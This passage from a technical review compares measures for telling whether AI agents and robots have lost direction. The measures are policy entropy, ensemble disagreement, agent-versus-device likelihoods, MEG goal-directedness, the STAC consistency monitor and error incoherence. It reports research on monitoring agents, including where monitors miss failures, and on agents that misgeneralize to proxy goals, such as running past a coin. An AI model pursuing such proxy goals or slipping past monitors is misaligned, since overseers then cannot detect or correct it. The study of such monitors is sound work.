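The shape of a robot's uncertainty can matter as well as its amount. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) uses entropy to choose between kinds of human help. The robot's policy can generate many possible continuations of its current movement. If these form two clear paths, a person can choose one by pressing one of two buttons. If they spread out in every direction, the person may have to steer the robot for a while. For each kind of help, the method estimates how much entropy would remain afterwards and weighs this against the effort required of the person.

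Ten people tried REALM on a task in which a robot arm picked up a part, fitted it into a holder and dropped it in a bin. The robot had no camera, so it could not see the part's location, the holder's angle or which bin was correct. Everyone completed the task both with REALM and with a simpler system that always asked them to take full control. REALM required significantly less time and input.

The researchers had built the uncertainty into the training data, so they knew when the robot would need a person. The study therefore tested whether the method could match the help to the uncertainty, but not whether entropy could detect novelty or failure. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that the robot may ask for help needlessly if its training examples include several equally valid paths. In a separate simulation, the policy sometimes reproduced too little of the variation in its training data, so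 it looked more certain than it should have.

### Language-model agents

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for helping language-model agents that search the web. The method averages the entropy of all the tokens in each step the agent takes, which consists of some written reasoning and an action such as a search. The researchers had another language model compare failed attempts with successful ones and mark the steps where the failed attempts went wrong. Entropy distinguished wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.62 for searches and other intermediate steps, and 0.72 for final answers. The researchers attribute the lower figure to exploration, since an agent trying several approaches can have high entropy even when it is working correctly.

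The thresholds come from estimating the entropy at which a step was equally likely to be right or wrong, and repeating the estimate on resampled data to get a range. Below the range, the agent continues alone. Above it, a second model gives advice based on past mistakes. Within the range, the chance of advice rises steadily with entropy from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Range for intermediate steps (nats) | Range for final answers (nats) |
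|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31–0.41 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88–1.38 | 0.71–0.82 |

A step entropy of 0.6 nats is above both ranges for the smaller agent and below both for the larger one, even though the models are from the same family. A threshold set for one agent can therefore be useless for another.

ExpSeek raised average accuracy on four sets of questions from 32.2% to 41.5% for the smaller agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the larger one. The thresholds and the record of past mistakes came from one of these sets, so the other three partly test whether the method transfers to new kinds of question. But giving advice at every opportunity worked about as well as giving it only when triggered by entropy. The table shows the smaller agent's results on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants.

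| When the agent got advice | Accuracy | Steps per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29.1% | 4.5 | 67 s |
| When entropy was high | 36.9% | 5.8 | 128 s |
| When another large model judged it necessary | 39.5% | 8.6 | 371 s |
| At every opportunity | 38.8% | 9.5 | 330 s |

Using entropy as the trigger mainly saved time. The interruptions may also have come at more useful moments, since far fewer of them achieved most of the gain. But the main comparison does not include a trigger that interrupts equally often at random, which might have done the same.

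Zhang and colleagues found that the advice also raised the agents' entropy during intermediate steps and lowered it in final answers, while accuracy improved. They interpret the rise as broader exploration. If they are right, a monitor that treated any rise in entropy as a loss of direction would have raised more alarms just as the agents began to search more effectively.

### None of these studies labels lost direction

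The studies test entropy against the value of help, task failure, lack of progress or wrong steps, and none of them records whether the agent still had a goal. Those outcomes can differ from lost direction, as can novelty:

| Case | Unfamiliar situation | Task fails | Direction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game agent runs past a coin that is in a new place | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robot drops a familiar cup on the way to the shelf | No | Yes | No |
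| A robot puts the corn in the pot in a new kitchen | Yes | No | No |
| A robot arm drifts about and happens to knock over the right object | No | No | Yes |

Karli and colleagues' label comes closest to identifying lost direction, because a robot that has lost direction will usually make no progress. But the label also covers robots that need help but clearly have a goal, such as one that skilfully puts the carrot in the pot when the instruction was to put the corn there. An annotator could watch the same recordings and divide the steps marked as needing help into those where the robot was pursuing a different goal and those where it had no recognisable goal. Comparing entropy between the two groups would test the link with lost direction much more directly than any of the results above.

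## Measures that separate uncertainty, indifference and lost direction

A policy entropy of 0.69 nats over two moves can mean that the agent doesn't know which is better, that both are equally good, or that the agent isn't heading toward any goal. Entropy is the same in all these cases, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Other measures use more information, such as the outputs of several networks, the path an agent takes through an episode, or its results over repeated runs.

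### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task separately, usually from different random starting points. As with the repeated runs in ASK, the entropy of the averaged policy is the members' average entropy plus the disagreement between them. ASK's trigger used only the total, but keeping the two parts apart is more informative. Here are two ensembles with the same averaged policy:

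| Members' probabilities for two moves | Averaged policy | Average entropy of members (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half: 0.99 and 0.01; half: 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

An ensemble's combined policy can have high entropy because every member is undecided, or because the members are nearly certain of different moves, training not having settled which is right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy as uncertainty that more data could not remove. In a policy, the average entropy also reflects ties between actions, deliberate randomness and any entropy bonus.

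Disagreement is also an incomplete measure of ignorance. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If every possible bias is equally likely, the disagreement is only 0.19 nats. If we know the coin always lands on the same side, but not which side, the disagreement is 0.69 nats. Disagreement is therefore highest when confident answers contradict each other, even though someone who considers every bias possible arguably knows less.

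Such clashes can arise when networks learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then tested them on zeros. When the colour of each training image revealed its group, the networks in an ensemble gave confident, conflicting answers for most zeros. When the training images had no such clue, the networks fully disagreed on few zeros, even though every zero was unfamiliar.

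A proxy goal is much like a shortcut, so disagreement among the members of an ensemble might reveal that training did not determine the goal, but only if the members learn different goals. Wimmer and colleagues point out that members that all learn the same shortcut will not disagree. In their experiment, when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents learned the same unintended goals across several random seeds, so an ensemble of their CoinRun agents would probably agree on running past the coin.

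Ties can cause the opposite error, because separately trained members may prefer different moves when several are equally good. Suppose one member gives two such moves probabilities of 0.905 and 0.095, which is typical of the imbalance Charniak measured, and another member reverses them. Their disagreement is 0.38 nats, although neither has anything left to learn about the choice. Comparing the members' predicted rewards for each move would avoid this error, because both should predict the same reward for both moves.

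Disagreement among an ensemble's members can still be a useful warning. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) found that an ensemble's uncertainty helped predict whether a CoinRun agent would suffer a catastrophe within a few steps. But a catastrophe, like other failures, is not evidence that the agent has lost direction.

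### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues directly compare how well a goal and an undirected rule explain a path. They use "agent" for a system that pursues a goal and "device" for one that follows a rule. In their experiments, an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons.

- A device chooses its next move from its last move and what is in the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, possible rules without randomness. The method also allows for noise in following a rule.
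- An agent has one balloon as its goal. It takes a best move towards the balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. If several moves are equally good, it splits the probability evenly among them.

The method averages over all the rules, and over all the goals and values of ε, to find how probable the observed path is under each kind of explanation. If both explanations start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

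P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The table shows results for five paths. Each explanation's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the path, so lower is better.

| Path | Cost as an agent (nats) | Cost as a device (nats) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | 0.999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 30.3 | 64.5 | Above 0.9999 |
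| Runs in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | Below 0.0001 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 144.1 | 141.6 | 0.08 |

The second result depends on allowing the agent to change its goal. If the goal must stay fixed, the agent explanation's score rises to 92.1 nats, which is worse than the device explanation's score.

Neither explanation fits the random path well. A uniformly random choice among four moves gives a negative log-likelihood of log 4 per step, or 138.6 nats in total, which is lower than under either explanation. If pure chance were added as a third explanation, with all three equally likely at the start, its probability would be about 95%. Including it would make a monitor for aimlessness more useful, because a probability of 0.08 could otherwise look like evidence for a definite rule.

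This method can detect a goal even when some moves are tied. Suppose a balloon is three squares to the right and three up, and an agent goes right, right, up, right, up, up. At four of these steps, both moves were equally good, so an agent that split its probability evenly between them had an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the balloon is the goal, the probability of this path is (1/2)⁴ × 1/7 = 1/112, where 1/7 comes from averaging over ε. Dividing by four, because there are four possible goals, gives 1/448. Under the device explanation, the path's probability is 1/2,400 if the move before it was up. Ignoring the other balloons, the probability of an agent is therefore 84% after six steps.

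If the agent had strictly alternated between right and up, the probability would have been only 31%, because a simple rule explains that path better. More steps, preferably with obstacles, would help distinguish a goal from a habit.

### A test on wrong goals and capability failures

Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralization formally as a case in which the agent earns little reward after the shift, but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a device does. They tested the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid.

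| Path | Cost as an agent (nats) | Cost as a device (nats) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after starting in an unfamiliar place | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguished pursuit of the wrong goal from capability failure, which entropy alone often cannot do. But the researchers scripted these paths instead of recording trained agents. The wrong-goal path was always a shortest path to the old location. The capability-failure path took up to 50 random steps, switching to a memorised route if it crossed one. A trained network may mix competent and incompetent behaviour in ways that are harder to classify.

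The result also depends on which goals the observer considers and how likely each is initially. If 400 squares are equally likely goals, the agent explanation starts with a penalty of log 400, or about 6 nats, which a short path may not provide enough evidence to overcome. A list of target squares also omits "keep moving right", the goal that best fits the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. The computation has to find the best moves for every goal on the list, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

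### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a set of rules. For a given goal, they consider policies that are as random as possible for each level of success. These policies favour better actions by an amount that depends on a number β. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of the goal. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

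MEG = maximum over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/n))]

Here π_β(a) is the probability the model policy assigns to the action the agent took, n is the number of available actions, and the sum is over all decisions in an episode. E is the average over the agent's own episodes. MEG therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than chance does.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and then moves one way. If it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model does the same. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Chance gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. The table adds some other mice:

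| Behaviour | Policy entropy (nats) | MEG for cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Goes left or right at random | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |

A uniformly random policy scores zero for every goal, because no goal predicts its actions better than chance. A mouse that always goes left is certain of its action, but the goal of reaching the cheese does not explain that action, so the mouse also scores zero for that goal.

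MEG also doesn't depend on how an agent chooses between equally good moves. Suppose two of four moves are equally good and the other two are equally bad. An agent that always makes the same good move has zero entropy, and one that picks between the good moves at random has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Both have a MEG of 0.69 nats, because the best-fitting model splits its probability evenly between the good moves.

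However, high entropy still limits the score, so MEG cannot distinguish an agent whose best policy is random or nearly random from one that is lost. No model can predict an agent's actions better on average than the agent's own probabilities do, so MEG is at most log n − H per decision. The best memoryless agent in the short corridor is so close to random that its score is at most 0.015 nats per step, or about 0.17 for an average episode. In the two-state task that Singh and colleagues analysed, the best memoryless policy is exactly uniform and scores zero.

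Even a small preference can produce a high total score over many steps. The agent in the earlier example, which moves right with probability 0.4, scores only 0.054 nats per step for the goal of moving right, but 27 nats over 500 steps on open ground. A fixed bias toward the right would produce the same score, so MEG rules out chance but not simple rules. The agents-and-devices comparison can rule out both.

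In a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues made an agent act more and more randomly. MEG fell towards zero for the intended goal. It also fell when they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, so the method can give a low score even when the goal isn't known in advance. Because the search may miss the best goal, its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

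### What a goal-directedness score can miss

A low MEG score means there is little evidence for a goal among the outcomes the observer chose to measure. The agent may care about something else. If the possible goals include an agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues use an unsigned score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs to it. Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for a robot in a home kitchen.

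Distribution shift can also remove the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, and MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, partly because an observer must decide how specific a goal is, such as whether it is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. This is a fair objection to treating one score as final, but comparing scores for the same list of goals before and after a shift can still show a change in behaviour.

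Limited ability can look like a missing goal too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids that it could see in full. Its actions varied more between runs and were further from optimal on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. The model had not necessarily lost its goal, since harder grids also demand more skill.

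The researchers estimated entropy by counting the model's actions over repeated runs. They could not use the probabilities of the action tokens, because these approached 1 once the model had finished its written reasoning. A monitor that used only those probabilities would have measured almost no uncertainty.

Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the model's internal state. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This kind of evidence can help distinguish an agent that is heading for the wrong square because it has misread the grid from one that is not heading for any particular square, but it does not prove that the agent uses the map to choose its actions.

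### Consistency and progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides robot failures into erratic ones, in which the robot's plan keeps changing, and steady ones, in which the robot confidently takes actions that do not complete the task. The paper presents a monitor for each type and calls the combination Sentinel.

Many robot policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans cover some of the same time steps. The consistency monitor, STAC, measures how far apart the two plans' probability distributions are for those steps and adds up the differences over the episode. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of about 95% of successful runs in familiar conditions.

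Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If two successive plans give each side a probability of 0.5, each plan has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the difference between them is zero. If the first plan gives left 0.99 and the next gives it 0.01, each has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, but the difference between them, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 4.5 nats. A robot that keeps switching sides like this may hit the obstacle.

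The progress monitor uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is failing, given a description of the task and a video of the robot so far. The table shows results for a simulated task in which two robots close a box whose size differs from those in training. Most failures in this test were erratic.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to familiar images | 100% | 0% |
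| Variance of the planned actions | 28% | 100% |
| STAC | 99% | 93% |
| Progress monitor | 69% | 95% |

The image monitor raised an alarm on every run because every box was unfamiliar. Variance, which measures spread much as entropy does, missed most of the failures. It also performed poorly in another task with several good ways to push an object, because both successful and failed runs could have high variance.

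STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where most failures were steady. Adding the progress monitor raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. This supports measuring changes of plan and lack of progress separately.

Neither monitor tests whether the agent has a goal. A policy that is uniformly random at every step is perfectly consistent, so STAC could miss an agent that is completely lost. The progress monitor measures progress on the task the robot's designers intended, so it should flag both a robot that has stalled and one that is skilfully putting the object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues put both failures in the steady category.

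*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, a method that predicts failure when a series of unfamiliar observations coincides with high uncertainty about actions. FIPER distinguished unfamiliar situations from failures and predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. Action uncertainty may therefore be more useful alongside a novelty detector than by itself.

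### Variation between repeated runs

Running the same task many times can show whether an agent's errors follow a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average outcome is from the correct one, and variance measures how much outcomes differ between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out.

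Suppose an agent should stop at position 0 on a line. If it always stops at 10, its mean squared error is 100 and its incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0. If it stops at −10 in half its runs and at 10 in the rest, the error is still 100 but incoherence is 1. If it stops equally often at 4 and 16, bias² is 100 and variance is 36, so incoherence is 36/136, or about 0.26.

Outcome variance depends on where an agent ends up, not on its individual actions. An agent that reaches the right place by a different path each time has no outcome variance, even if its policy entropy is high.

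Hägele and colleagues tested several 2025 language models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones.

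The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to be inconsistent than to come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond what the measure can show. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, points out that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as highly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length is also consistent with other conclusions. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

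Incoherence alone cannot show whether an agent has lost direction. An agent that gets stuck at the same door in every run has an incoherence of 0, and so does one that always goes to the same wrong place. High incoherence does not prove aimlessness, because an agent may pursue a clear goal in each run but choose a different one each time. It is therefore better to test each run for goal-directedness before comparing the outcomes.

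### Five agents compared

The table applies four of these measures to five agents. "Progress" means progress on the intended task.

| Agent | Policy entropy | Ensemble disagreement | Goal-directedness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost:** wanders at random in a new building | High | Low if every member is undecided; high if members confidently choose different ways | Near zero | None, except by luck |
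| **Stuck:** keeps pushing against a door frame | Low | Low if every member would push too | Low, unless staying there counts as a possible goal | None |
| **Wrong goal:** runs past the coin | Low | Low if members share the proxy goal | High if the proxy goal is on the list | None after it passes the coin |
| **Tied options:** takes one of many shortest paths to the exit | High | Low, unless members break ties differently | High | Steady |
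| **Searching:** looks for an exit it cannot see, without memory | High | Low if members have learned the same way of searching | Near zero if the best search is almost random | Irregular |

The lost agent and the searching agent can look the same on all four measures, at least until the searching agent finds the exit. An observer could tell them apart by changing the environment, for example by opening a door so that the exit comes into view. The searching agent should then walk to the exit, while the lost agent would probably keep wandering. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that interventions might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones. The observer would first need to check that the agent can recognise an exit, because an agent that cannot would also keep wandering.
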